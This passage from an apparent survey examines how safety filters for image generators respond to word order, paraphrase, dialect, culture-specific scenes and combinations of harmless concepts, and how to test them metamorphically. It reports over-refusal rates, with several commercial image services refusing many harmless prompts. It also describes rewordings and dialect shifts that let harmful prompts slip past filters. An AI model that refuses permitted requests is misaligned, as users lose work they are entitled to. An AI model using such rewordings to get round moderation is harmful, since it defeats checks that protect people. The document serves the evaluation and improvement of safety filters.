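For CLIP, this gives 0.90 to 0.92, so an embedding that contained the bird but not the swamp would score about as high as CLIP did. Word2Vec clearly adds up words, because its score of 0.99 is far above its own baseline of 0.72, but CLIP's scores can't show that it does the same. The study also never reversed the two words, so it doesn't measure the effect of order directly.

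Rewording a search can change which pictures CLIP finds. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) ran 190 search queries through seven versions of CLIP and ranked about a million video frames by their similarity to each query. They then edited the queries and measured how much the ranking changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap, with more weight on the top of the list. The baseline in their statistical model was 0.568, so edits that mostly preserve the meaning often led to quite different results.

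Paraphrases and synonyms changed the rankings a great deal. Reducing a query to its nouns or keywords did too, but shuffling the remaining words mattered less than removing the others. This is consistent with a model that depends more on which words occur than on their order. Tran and Rossetto did not shuffle full sentences, because that would have destroyed the grammar, so their result doesn't cover swaps that keep a sentence grammatical, such as exchanging the cat and the mouse.

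They also related each change in ranking to the distance that the query's embedding had moved:

$$B = \log\!\left(\frac{\text{change in ranking} \times \text{average distance between queries}}{\text{distance moved by the edit}}\right)$$

A high $B$ means that a small movement of the embedding had a large effect on the results. $B$ was highest for changes to punctuation and capital letters. Adding a full stop hardly moves the embedding but can still reorder the results, probably because many frames are almost equally similar to the query.

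Such tiny shifts in score are less likely to change a filter's decision than a ranking, because the decision changes only if the score crosses the threshold. Tran and Rossetto warn that brittleness could make moderation inconsistent, but they didn't test a filter. The CLIP version with a large language model as its text encoder handled paraphrases best but did poorly when queries were cut to keywords, so a stronger encoder doesn't protect against every kind of rewording.

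These results also matter for some classifiers. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* describes NSFW-T as running the prompt through CLIP's text encoder and classifying the resulting embedding. Such a classifier can amplify small differences between embeddings that would barely affect a similarity score, provided its training labels depend on those differences.

### Language-model judges

A language-model judge generates its verdict as text, and the probability it gives to the word "unsafe" can serve as the score. Its policy is also written in words, so an operator can state a rule directly, such as "block the request if the cat is doing the chasing." A model that follows the grammar can apply this rule to any word order, including passive sentences and other forms that nobody listed in advance.

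There seems to be no published test of how current moderation models judge the same words in different orders. The nearest evidence comes from *Safety Reconstructed*, in which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained for moderation, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. They placed the decisive phrase at the start, middle or end of a text and added increasing amounts of neutral filler. Several models became much less accurate when the phrase came early in a long text. In one example, moving the words "credit card details" reversed a decision.

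*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found the opposite pattern for LLaMA-3, a general-purpose model. In texts of 1,500 tokens, it detected harmful sentences best at the start and worst at the end. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the task. Both studies used chat text, and their longest inputs were far longer than a typical image prompt, so the effect on a one-sentence prompt may be much smaller. They also moved whole phrases or sentences, so they provide little evidence about whether a judge can tell who is chasing whom.

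The judge's score also depends on the wording of the operator's instructions. *Safety-Flag* (2026) asked models to answer with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag", then swapped the letters. On XSTest, a test that includes harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, the swap cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate from 97% to 33%. Rewording the policy while keeping the original letters lowered it to 49%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate changed less, from 21% to 16% after the swap and to 24% after the rewording. These are small models from 2024, and larger ones may react less.

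*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found a similar effect when a language model judged chat answers under 12 versions of its instructions. For copyright, the share of answers it judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points. In both studies, the text under judgment stayed the same. Two services could therefore use the same model and reach different decisions on "a mouse chasing a cat in the snow" because they phrase their policies differently.

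### Image filters

Word order normally affects an image filter's decision only by changing the picture. Stable Diffusion's original filter is a well-documented example because Rando, Paleka and colleagues (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022) used the public code for version 1.4 to work out how it operates.

CLIP's image encoder first turns the finished picture $I$ into an embedding $g(I)$. The filter compares this with 17 stored embeddings, each of which CLIP's text encoder produced from a description of a forbidden concept. Each concept $c$ has its own threshold $\tau_c$. The filter blocks the picture if, for at least one concept,

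$$S\bigl(g(I), f(c)\bigr) > \tau_c - \Delta(I)$$

Here $S$ is the cosine similarity, $f(c)$ is the stored text embedding, and $\Delta(I)$ is usually zero. The filter also stores three "special care" concepts. If the picture is close enough to any of them, $\Delta(I)$ becomes positive, which lowers all 17 thresholds and makes the filter stricter.

This rule compares the picture with embeddings of the concept descriptions, not with the user's prompt. Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP behaves like a bag of words when it matches pictures with text. If an operator added "a cat chasing a mouse" as an eighteenth concept, a picture of a mouse chasing a cat would probably score nearly the same as a picture of a cat chasing a mouse. The filter might then block both pictures or neither, whatever the user had written.

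Other image filters work without stored descriptions. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* includes one that classifies CLIP's image embedding directly, and another, Q16, that compares the embedding with learned representations of risky and harmless images and picks the closer one. Either could in principle learn from labelled pictures to tell the two chases apart, if the embedding contains enough information about who is chasing whom.

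Some checks on the finished image also take the prompt as input. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a vision-language model receives both and is told to accept the result only if both are safe. Reordering the prompt can change the decision of such a check even if the image stays the same.

### When a changed score changes the decision

For a filter with a score, two versions of a prompt, $p$ and $p'$, get different decisions when their scores $s(p)$ and $s(p')$ lie on opposite sides of the threshold:

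$$\min\bigl(s(p), s(p')\bigr) \le \tau < \max\bigl(s(p), s(p')\bigr)$$

In the table, the transformer classifier scores the two forbidden prompts 0.62 and 0.47. The decision flips because the threshold of 0.50 lies between these scores. Both prompts describe the same scene, so one of the decisions must be wrong. A drop of the same size from 0.90 to 0.75 would not change the decision. The judge's scores of 0.97 and 0.04 also lie on opposite sides of the threshold, but that flip is correct because the scene has changed.

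It follows that small changes matter only near the threshold. If reordering never moves the score by more than $d$, the decision can flip only for prompts that satisfy

$$|s(p) - \tau| \le d$$

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts and reordering moves each score by at most 0.05. With a threshold of 0.50, reordering can change the filter's decision only for prompts that score between 0.45 and 0.55. If 150 prompts fall in that range, at most 150 of the 10,000 decisions can change. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would only shift the problem to prompts that score between 0.55 and 0.65, and there might be more or fewer of those.

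An average change in score is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions flip. A filter whose scores shift by 0.10 on average may never change a decision if all its prompts score near 0 or 1. Another filter's scores may shift by only 0.02, yet its decisions may flip often because many of its prompts score close to the threshold. The prompts near the threshold are probably mostly borderline requests, for which the correct decision is also hardest to determine.

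Rewording can also change the score a lot, as in Kim and colleagues' example of the unmade bed, where a paraphrase moved it by 0.62. Lek and colleagues show how such large changes can arise. They gave moderation models a prompt in ten steps, adding a tenth of the text each time, and recorded the score after each step. With many of the models, the score jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as an unsafe-looking fragment appeared, even if the rest of the prompt made it harmless.

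If a moderation model's score jumps when a prompt contains a certain fragment, few prompts score near the threshold, so small shifts in the score rarely change the model's decisions. But rewording that adds, removes or splits up the fragment can move the score from one end of the scale to the other. Word and phrase lists are the extreme case, since an entry either matches or doesn't. A score far from the threshold makes a decision stable under rewording only if the score changes smoothly with the wording, which is often doubtful for current moderation models.

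### Why the filter and the generator can disagree about a prompt

Even if a prompt filter interprets the text perfectly, the generator may draw something else. Under the stand-in policy, the judge correctly allows "a mouse chasing a cat in the snow", but a generator that defaults to the familiar scene will draw the cat chasing the mouse, which is forbidden. If the generator reversed the roles as often as CogView-3-Plus did for "a cat chasing a dog", a perfect prompt filter would let through a forbidden picture in 60% of cases.

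The two errors can also cancel out. The word list wrongly blocks the third prompt because it ignores order, but the block happens to prevent a forbidden picture, which the generator would have drawn because it ignored the roles. Someone who looked only at the pictures might conclude that the word list had handled the request correctly.

One reason the filter and the generator disagree is that they often use different text encoders. A filter may classify CLIP embeddings while the generator uses T5. In Wang and colleagues' small generators, adding "the" to a prompt made spatial relations much less accurate with T5 but not with CLIP. A filter and a generator with these encoders could react quite differently to the same harmless edit.

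Filters and generators also have different training goals. A filter learns to separate permitted prompts from forbidden ones, so it can ignore details that don't help with this, such as which animal stands on the left. Because a generator learns to reproduce pictures, it has to put each animal somewhere, even if the prompt doesn't specify where. Changing "a cat and a dog" to "a dog and a cat" can therefore rearrange the picture while barely changing the filter's score.

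Even if the filter and the generator shared a text encoder, they could use its embeddings differently. Spingarn and colleagues found that the image network in recent generators can often work out relations itself. A filter that compares whole-prompt embeddings lacks this step, so it may miss a distinction that appears in the image.

Finally, the filter and the generator may not receive the same text. If a language model rewrites the prompt after the filter has checked it, the filter's decision applies to wording that the generator never receives. Length limits can have a similar effect. A filter may block a long prompt because of a forbidden phrase near the end, even though the generator's encoder would have cut that phrase off and the image would not have contained the forbidden detail.

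## How often does wording change what is blocked?

It is unknown how often word order alone changes a filter's decision. A brief search found no study that changes only the order of a prompt's words and records whether an image system blocks the result. Two studies come close. Du and colleagues rearranged three nouns in a fixed template, but they recorded only which objects appeared in the picture. Fu and colleagues got new policy warnings after swapping subject and object, but those swaps changed the scene.

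There is more evidence about wording in general. Kim and colleagues compared the same requests in standard English and in dialect. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often image services refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts for scenes that are offensive in one part of the world but ordinary elsewhere. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of concepts that are harmless separately but form a harmful picture together.

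| Prompts compared | Words | Scene | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English and dialect | Change | Meant to stay the same | May change |
| Harmless requests before and after rewording | Change | Often changes | No control |
| Culture-specific scenes and controls | Change | Changes | No control |
| Single concepts and pairs of concepts | Change | Changes | No test |

Only the dialect study tries to keep the scene the same when the wording changes, so it is the only one where different filter decisions should always mean that one is wrong.

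### One request in six kinds of English

Kim and colleagues started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English. Of these, 2,216 were harmful and came from *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, and 2,400 were harmless and based on picture captions. The language model GPT-5.4 translated each prompt into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Chicano English, Colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, which gave 23,080 pairs of original and translated prompts.

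Every version went through the three prompt filters NSFW-T, LatentGuard and OpenAI's Moderation API. Kim and colleagues describe NSFW-T as a classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but *T2I-RiskyPrompt* says it uses CLIP's text encoder.

The table shows the share of prompts that each filter blocked. The dialect figures are the standard English rates plus the changes that Kim and colleagues report.

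| Version | NSFW-T, harmful | NSFW-T, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | Moderation API, harmful | Moderation API, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 37.3% | 3.8% | 30.0% | 0.2% |
| AAVE | 88.1% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 2.8% | 28.2% | 0.2% |
| Singaporean | 74.1% | 21.3% | 41.9% | 8.6% | 28.5% | 0.3% |
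| Indian | 69.4% | 15.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 29.8% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 73.2% | 8.0% | 41.7% | 6.5% | 25.4% | 0.2% |

NSFW-T blocked nearly three times as many harmless prompts in Chicano English as in standard English, although it blocked fewer in Jamaican English. The Moderation API, by contrast, almost never blocked a harmless prompt, but it missed slightly more harmful ones in dialect than in standard English. In a smaller test in other languages, the API's detection rate for harmful prompts fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic.

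LatentGuard caught 52.4% of the harmful prompts written in AAVE, compared with 37.3% of their standard English versions. Kim and colleagues say that it "over-flags" harmful dialect prompts, but blocking a harmful prompt is the right decision. Although the unequal treatment is real, the error in these pairs is mostly that the filter missed the standard English version.

A change in the blocking rate gives only the minimum number of prompts whose decisions changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. NSFW-T's rate for harmless prompts was 28.17 percentage points higher in Chicano English than in standard English, so at least 676 of the 2,400 prompts went from allowed to blocked. In Indian English the rate rose by only 0.12 points, a net change of about three prompts, but many more decisions may have changed. The Moderation API's largest drop was 4.60 points, in Jamaican English,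 so at least 102 of the 2,216 harmful prompts were blocked in standard English but allowed in the dialect.

The choice of filter changed the share of harmful prompts blocked more than any dialect did. In standard English, the filters blocked between 30.0% and 71.6% of harmful prompts, with the Moderation API blocking the fewest. Its low rate may be partly because *T2I-RiskyPrompt* includes categories such as logos and political figures, which a general list of harms might not cover.

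### Dialect or just unusual text?

Kim and colleagues tested whether a filter reacts to any text that looks unfamiliar. They added random typing errors to the standard prompts until CLIP's embedding had moved about as far as it did for the dialect version, and repeated this with five sets of random errors. If unfamiliarity fully explained the dialect's effect, the typos should have had a similar effect.

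Typos changed the share of harmless prompts that NSFW-T blocked by at most 0.41 percentage points, compared with 28.17 points for Chicano English.

The results for the other two filters are less clear. Typos raised LatentGuard's blocking of harmless prompts by 2.5 to 5.2 points, and for three of the five dialects they raised it more than the dialect did. With the Moderation API, typos matched to Jamaican English lowered detection of harmful prompts by 2.79 points, more than half the dialect's effect. Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters react to features of dialect rather than to unusual text in general. Their evidence is strong for NSFW-T but only partial for the Moderation API.

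Typos are also an imperfect control because a filter may miss a harmful word once it is misspelled, whereas a dialect version may keep the word intact and change the grammar around it. Neither condition isolates word order, since the dialect versions can change vocabulary, spelling, grammar and order together.

The comparison also depends on whether the translations describe the same scenes. Kim and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate all the dialect prompts back into standard English, and three automatic measures showed negligible differences from the originals. However, no native speakers checked the translations.

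In CLIP's embeddings, the harmless prompts in Chicano English had an average similarity of 0.61 to the originals, only slightly above the 0.56 average for two different standard prompts from the same category. Chicano English had the lowest similarity of any dialect and the largest increase in over-blocking by NSFW-T, so some of that increase could come from changes in content. But CLIP is also sensitive to surface wording, so a low similarity doesn't prove that the scene changed.

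### Guards inside the generator

Without any safety method, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced about equally harmful pictures from the standard and dialect versions of a prompt. One of the two image filters gave pictures from harmful standard prompts an average score of 51.3, and no dialect changed either filter's average by more than 1.89 points. The prompt filters' uneven decisions therefore don't reflect differences in the pictures the generator would have produced.

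Kim and colleagues then added two methods that change the picture instead of refusing the request. PromptGuard steers the generator away from harmful content by attaching a fixed set of trained numbers to the prompt's embedding. Safe Latent Diffusion does so by steering the denoising. The images for both prompts in a pair started from the same noise.

Because neither method issues a refusal, the study estimated over-blocking from how far the picture moved away from the request:

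$$D = S\bigl(f(p), g(I_{\text{plain}})\bigr) - S\bigl(f(p), g(I_{\text{guarded}})\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is the cosine similarity between CLIP's text embedding $f$ and its image embedding $g$, $I_{\text{plain}}$ is the picture generated without the safety method, and $I_{\text{guarded}}$ is the picture generated with it. The prompt $p$ is always the standard English one, even when the picture was generated from a dialect version. A harmless request counted as over-blocked if $D$ exceeded 0.1.

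With PromptGuard, the rate was 20.2% for standard English and between 39.7% and 49.8% for the dialects. Even Indian English, which barely affected NSFW-T or the Moderation API, almost doubled the rate. With Safe Latent Diffusion, the rate was about 1% for standard English and slightly lower for every dialect. The measure is rough because similarity can also drop when the style or layout changes or when the image is generally worse. Kim and colleagues therefore don't treat any single case as confirmed over-blocking.

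For harmful requests, Kim and colleagues took the pairs in which both pictures were harmful without a safety method and counted how many stayed harmful with one on. Both methods suppressed more harmful content in Jamaican English than in standard English. With PromptGuard, 5.5% of the Jamaican English pictures stayed harmful, compared with 14.4% of the standard English ones. With Safe Latent Diffusion, the shares were 54.1% and 66.4%. No other dialect changed the share by more than 3.5 points. These figures come from the five-category image filter. Both methods rely on CLIP's text embedding, and Kim and colleagues suggest that Jamaican English shifts harmful prompts within it, but they did not test this.

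### A little dialect in the training data

Filters like NSFW-T may over-block dialect because their training data contained little of it. Kim and colleagues trained new versions of the DistilBERT classifier on their own prompts, keeping the amount of data constant and varying the share in dialect. When trained only on standard English, the classifier averaged 95.0% accuracy, but 68.2% on its worst combination of dialect and label. For harmless prompts, its blocking rate in dialect differed from its rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points.

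When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, that gap fell below 0.2 points. At 0.5%, the gap averaged 5.2 points, or 3.0 when every training batch contained roughly equal numbers of prompts from each group. Results at 0.5% varied widely between runs, so the benefit of balanced batches is uncertain.

The retrained classifiers were often more than 99.9% accurate, which suggests that the task was easy. The harmful prompts came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from captions, so a classifier could have learned to tell the two sources apart by style. The experiment supports adding dialect to the training data, but a filter that judges real requests may need much more of it than 1%.

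### Permitted requests that services refuse

Cheng and colleagues tested a commercial image service, which the dialect study did not, with 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones in nine categories, such as violence, privacy and copyright. They wanted harmless prompts that a cautious service might refuse, for example because of an alarming word in a safe context.

Many of the prompts began as questions for testing chat models. Gemini 2.0 Flash turned them into picture requests and discarded those it classified as harmful. Human annotators agreed with more than 92% of its harmless labels in every category. The researchers then ran each prompt eight times through Chameleon-7B, an open model, and kept those it refused often enough. Because the prompts were selected this way, the refusal rates are probably much higher than they would be for everyday prompts.

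The main comparison used 1,800 of the harmless prompts. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT needed manual testing, so it received only 100 prompts per category from each set.

| Service | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an image filter | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| DALL-E 3 through the programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 38.7 |
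| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 19.5 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 18.7 |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 24.6 |

Services that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. With the same wording, the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3 refused 51.7% of harmless requests, while the programming interface refused only 18.5%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT applied a stricter policy for the general public.

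Refusal rates varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3.0% of those about copyright. It masks refused pictures in black, and Cheng and colleagues attribute its pattern of refusals to an image filter for sexual, violent and similar content. Such a filter has little to detect in a picture that copies a protected character.

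The harmful prompts are rewritten versions of the harmless ones, so a good filter should refuse them more often. In the category of illegal activities, two services refused them less often. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74.0% of the harmless prompts and 67.0% of the harmful ones, a difference that could be chance with 100 prompts in each group. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%, a gap that is hard to explain by chance. This result fits Cheng and colleagues' claim that some systems rely heavily on sensitive keywords, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording because the two versions describe different scenes.

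A smaller experiment in the same study compares wordings more directly. Gemini 2.0 Flash reworded harmless prompts in two categories, and people judged whether each new version kept the original meaning. The table shows the refusal rates before and after rewording.

| Category | Meaning kept | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
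| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

The drops are large, but many of the reworded prompts asked for something else. For illegal activities, refusals by DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT fell by 71 percentage points, and 56% of the prompts lost their original meaning. If both figures cover the same prompts, changes of meaning could explain at most 56 of those points, so at least 15 must come from prompts that kept their meaning. In the other five comparisons, changes of meaning could explain the entire drop. Some decisions may also have changed because a second run produced a different picture.

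All of these systems date from 2024 or earlier, so current refusal rates may be quite different.

### Scenes that are offensive in one culture

A filter can sometimes handle the words correctly but lack the information needed to judge the scene. CuRSE-Bench contains 10,709 prompts for scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but contain an insult, a political code or a religious offence in one region. It also has 2,648 control prompts whose harm is recognisable anywhere. The prompts cover six regions and ten types of harm.

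Jang and colleagues collected 1,452 culture-specific symbols, gestures and practices, each with at least two independent sources for its harmful meaning. Two student researchers for each region, at least one a native speaker, had to approve each entry. A language model then wrote an average of 7.4 prompts per entry, and native speakers reviewed all the prompts that remained.

They tested a subset on five open generators that shared a prompt filter and had built-in image filters. The table shows the share of prompts that passed, with culture-specific prompts first and controls second.

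| Generator | Prompt filter | Image filter | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 98.9%, 92.1% | 98.9%, 96.4% | 97.8%, 90.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 | 98.9%, 92.1% | 97.8%, 97.1% | 96.7%, 90.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 98.9%, 92.1% | 97.8%, 92.1% | 96.7%, 87.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 98.9%, 92.1% | 95.0%, 91.4% | 94.4%, 83.6% |
| FLUX.1 | 98.9%, 92.1% | 97.2%, 95.0% | 96.1%, 89.3% |

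On average, 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts passed both filters, as did 88.1% of the controls, whose harm can be recognised without local knowledge. The high pass rate for culture-specific prompts is therefore mostly due to the filters blocking very little in this benchmark. Missing cultural knowledge might explain the difference of about eight points.

Even those eight points are uncertain. The published percentages all fit counts out of 180 culture-specific prompts and 140 controls, which suggests that the test used a small subset of the benchmark. If so, the prompt filter blocked two culture-specific prompts and 11 controls. The two sets also differ in subject, since the full benchmark has no political or religious controls. The pass rate counts only the filters' decisions, so it doesn't show how many of the finished pictures contained the offensive detail.

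Llama Guard 4, a stronger prompt filter, gave a very different result, blocking 54.4% of the culture-specific prompts and 50.5% of the controls in the full benchmark. It blocked only 37.1% on religious harm, where the offence often depends entirely on a symbol.

The Stable Diffusion image filter performed poorly on the full benchmark, passing 99.2% of pictures from the culture-specific prompts and 96.9% of those from the controls. Jang and colleagues also ran it on pictures from an older safety benchmark with more explicit prompts, and 93.3% passed. Only the sexual category had a low pass rate (35.8%), so the filter mostly detects sexual content.

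Another part of the study kept the prompts the same and changed the information given to the judge. A language model scored each scene for harm from 0 to 10, either with general knowledge only or in the role of a regional expert with a short description of the region's history and norms. On culture-specific prompts, the average score was 6.92 without the regional description and 7.74 with it. On controls, the averages were almost equal, at 6.65 without it and 6.63 with it.

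Telling the judge to act as an expert doesn't alone explain the increase. For prompts from East Asia, the average score was 7.67 with the right regional description, 7.45 without one, and 7.16 with the one for Europe. However, the result depended on the wording of the instructions. In a pilot with 120 prompts, a hint to look for coded meanings and a warning against inflated scores turned the gain into a loss of 0.10 points.

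CuRSE-Bench provides little evidence about paraphrase and none about word order, because its two sets of prompts describe different scenes. It does complicate the idea of a correct decision, since the same picture may break the rules in one country and be unremarkable in another. A filter with one worldwide rule must either miss the offence in the first country or over-block elsewhere.

### Harmless concepts, harmful combination

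Two concepts that are harmless on their own can make a harmful picture when combined. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called TwoHamsters from 51 such pairs. The largest of its six categories are hate speech and discrimination (14 pairs) and violence and physical harm (12 pairs).

Language models proposed pairs of concepts while role-playing people of different ages, religions and occupations, and experts chose which pairs to keep. Another language model then wrote prompts for each pair and for its two concepts separately. After screening, 5,851 prompts with both concepts and 11,702 with a single concept remained. The single-concept prompts test whether each concept is harmless alone and whether the generator can draw it.

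A generator may avoid the harmful picture only because it fails to draw one of the objects. To separate this from real caution, Zhang and colleagues used two rates. For $N$ prompts, let $B$ be the number of pictures that show both concepts and $H$ the number that show both and have the harmful meaning. The rates are

$$\text{avoided overall} = 1 - \frac{H}{N}, \qquad \text{avoided when both appear} = 1 - \frac{H}{B}$$

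A trained image classifier made these judgments, since people could not check every picture.

| Generator | Both concepts appear | Avoided overall | Avoided when both appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 58.5% | 14.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 76.8% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT Image 2 | 87.8% | 16.0% | 4.2% |

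Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not produce the harmful combination in 58.5% of cases, mainly because it often left out an object. When it drew both objects, the result was harmful 85% of the time. Better generators follow the prompt more closely, so they produce the harmful combination more often.

FLUX.1's figures exaggerate this trend. During screening, the researchers used FLUX.1 to generate an image for each prompt and removed prompts whose images didn't show the right concepts or the intended meaning, so the remaining prompts were ones FLUX.1 had already handled as intended.

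The study tested OpenAI's GPT Image 2 on a smaller set of 510 prompts through its programming interface. Both concepts appeared in 87.8% of cases. If the study counted refusals as missing pictures, the other 12.2% includes both refusals and incomplete pictures, so OpenAI's checks stopped at most about one request in eight.

Separate filters did little better, with the possible exception of NSFW-T, the only prompt filter tested. Six image filters caught between 0% (Stable Diffusion's original filter) and 52.9% of the harmful pictures from FLUX.1. NSFW-T caught 83.1%, but its published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 35% of the safe samples. Much of its success may therefore come from flagging prompts readily, whether or not it detects the relation between the two concepts. Combining it with the best image filter, Q16, raised detection to 92.1% with about the same rate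 of false alarms.

### Why separate scores miss a combination

A harmless stand-in for a real safety policy shows the difficulty. Suppose a children's picture service forbids images of predators with their prey. It blocks a fox with a hen and a cat with a mouse, but permits a fox with a cat and a hen with a mouse.

The simplest filter scores each concept separately and blocks a prompt if any score exceeds the threshold. Each of the four animals is permitted alone, so each must score below the threshold, and this filter would therefore permit every pair.

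Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem. With $s$ for an animal's score and $\tau$ for the threshold, the filter has to satisfy these conditions for the forbidden pairs:

$$s(\text{fox}) + s(\text{hen}) > \tau, \qquad s(\text{cat}) + s(\text{mouse}) > \tau$$

For the permitted pairs, it has to satisfy these:

$$s(\text{fox}) + s(\text{cat}) \le \tau, \qquad s(\text{hen}) + s(\text{mouse}) \le \tau$$

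The first line requires the four scores to add up to more than $2\tau$, and the second requires them to add up to no more than $2\tau$, so no set of scores can satisfy both. The filter needs to respond to the pair itself, for example through an extra score for "fox" and "hen" together.

Listing the pairs is impractical for a large vocabulary, because 10,000 concepts form almost 50 million pairs. A filter therefore has to generalise from the pairs in its training data to new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training two image filters, MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision, on TwoHamsters. The table shows the share of harmful pictures that each filter caught.

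| Image filter | Before training | After training, familiar pairs | After training, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.5% | 90.6% | 68.3% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.7% | 84.9% | 69.9% |

On new pairs, both filters still caught about three times as many harmful pictures as before training, so the drop that Zhang and colleagues present as a failure to generalise is only a partial failure. But MultiHeaded's published scores imply that roughly half of the pictures it flagged on new pairs were safe. It may have learned to flag certain objects without learning which combinations are harmful.

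Removing concepts from the generator was also of limited use. Nine methods of doing this raised the overall rate at which Stable Diffusion XL avoided harmful combinations from 22.8% to between 24.4% and 44.6%, and all of them made it worse at drawing unrelated concepts.

TwoHamsters tests whether a filter can evaluate two concepts together. Its prompts don't reverse the concepts' roles, so the results don't show whether a filter can distinguish who is doing what to whom.

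## How can a filter be tested for sensitivity to order and phrasing?

Metamorphic testing can check a filter without first establishing the correct decision for every prompt, which is hard to do for thousands of prompts. Software testers use this method for many programs whose correct output is hard to determine. They run the program on an input and on an edited version of it, then check whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For a filter, the simplest relation is that the decision must stay the same when an edit leaves the scene the same. If the decision changes, one of the two decisions is wrong, even if nobody has yet determined which.

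*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to text moderation, *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) to image moderation, and *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) to audio moderation. All three test general moderation software, not filters for image prompts. *MTTM* edits only harmful texts, so it can find harmful texts that the software misses but not harmless texts that the software blocks.

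A filter that allows everything would pass any test of consistency. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, found a similar problem in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. On one dataset, rephrasing the question changed the model's answer in only 1.5% of cases. In the other 98.5%, the model also gave the same answer when they removed the X-ray. A test of word order therefore needs pairs of prompts that should get different decisions, as well as pairs that should get the same decision.

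### Writing the policy and the pairs

The stand-in policy forbids pictures of a cat chasing a mouse, but it doesn't specify whether a cat creeping up on a mouse is chasing it, whether a toy mouse counts, or what to do if a prompt leaves the roles unclear. Until the policy covers such cases, testers can't tell an error from a defensible decision. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, compare policies on six points that also work as a checklist for writing one: how binding each rule is, what it covers, its exceptions, the burden of proof, the default decision, and how much risk counts as a violation.

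If the filter is a language model applying a written policy, the policy's wording must stay fixed during the test. Weng and colleagues had four small models judge records of AI agents' actions under differently worded versions of the same policy. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed a larger share of verdicts than rerunning the original did, by up to 9.1 percentage points. For three of the four models, the most disruptive edit only moved the exceptions to the front of the policy, so clause order can matter as well as wording.

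With the policy settled, the testers write pairs of prompts and record the correct decision for each prompt.

| Purpose of the pair | First prompt | Second prompt | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene, forbidden | "a cat chasing a mouse in the snow" | "a cat in the snow chasing a mouse" | Block both |
| Same scene, permitted | "a mouse chasing a cat in the snow" | "a mouse in the snow chasing a cat" | Allow both |
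| Different scenes, only one forbidden | "a cat chasing a mouse" | "a mouse chasing a cat" | Block, allow |
| Different scenes, both permitted | "a white cat beside a black mouse" | "a black cat beside a white mouse" | Allow both |
| Control | "a cat chasing a mouse" | The same words with an extra space at the end | Block both |

Building several pairs from the same prompt, as SemVarBench does, makes the effects of different edits easier to compare. The control pair shows how often the filter reacts to an edit that no reader would notice. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, used such a control to test models that check AI agents' actions. They found that the flip rate for English rewordings was at most 1.4 percentage points above the control's for every general-purpose model.

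*MTTM* requires that edits preserve the meaning, resemble what real users write and follow a clear definition. The second requirement rules out scrambled prompts such as "mouse a chasing cat a", because a filter's response to gibberish is poor evidence of how it handles ordinary requests.

The permitted prompts in a test should resemble the forbidden ones, as the harmless but alarming requests collected by Cheng and colleagues do. Otherwise a filter can separate the two groups by style or subject. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a procedure that rewrites a harmful prompt by changing only the harmful part and keeping the subject, style, lighting and viewpoint. It discards the pair if the new prompt is still harmful, introduces another kind of harm or changes the rest of the scene. The paper uses these pairs to adjust a generator,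 but the same rules suit a filter test.

### Confirming the meaning

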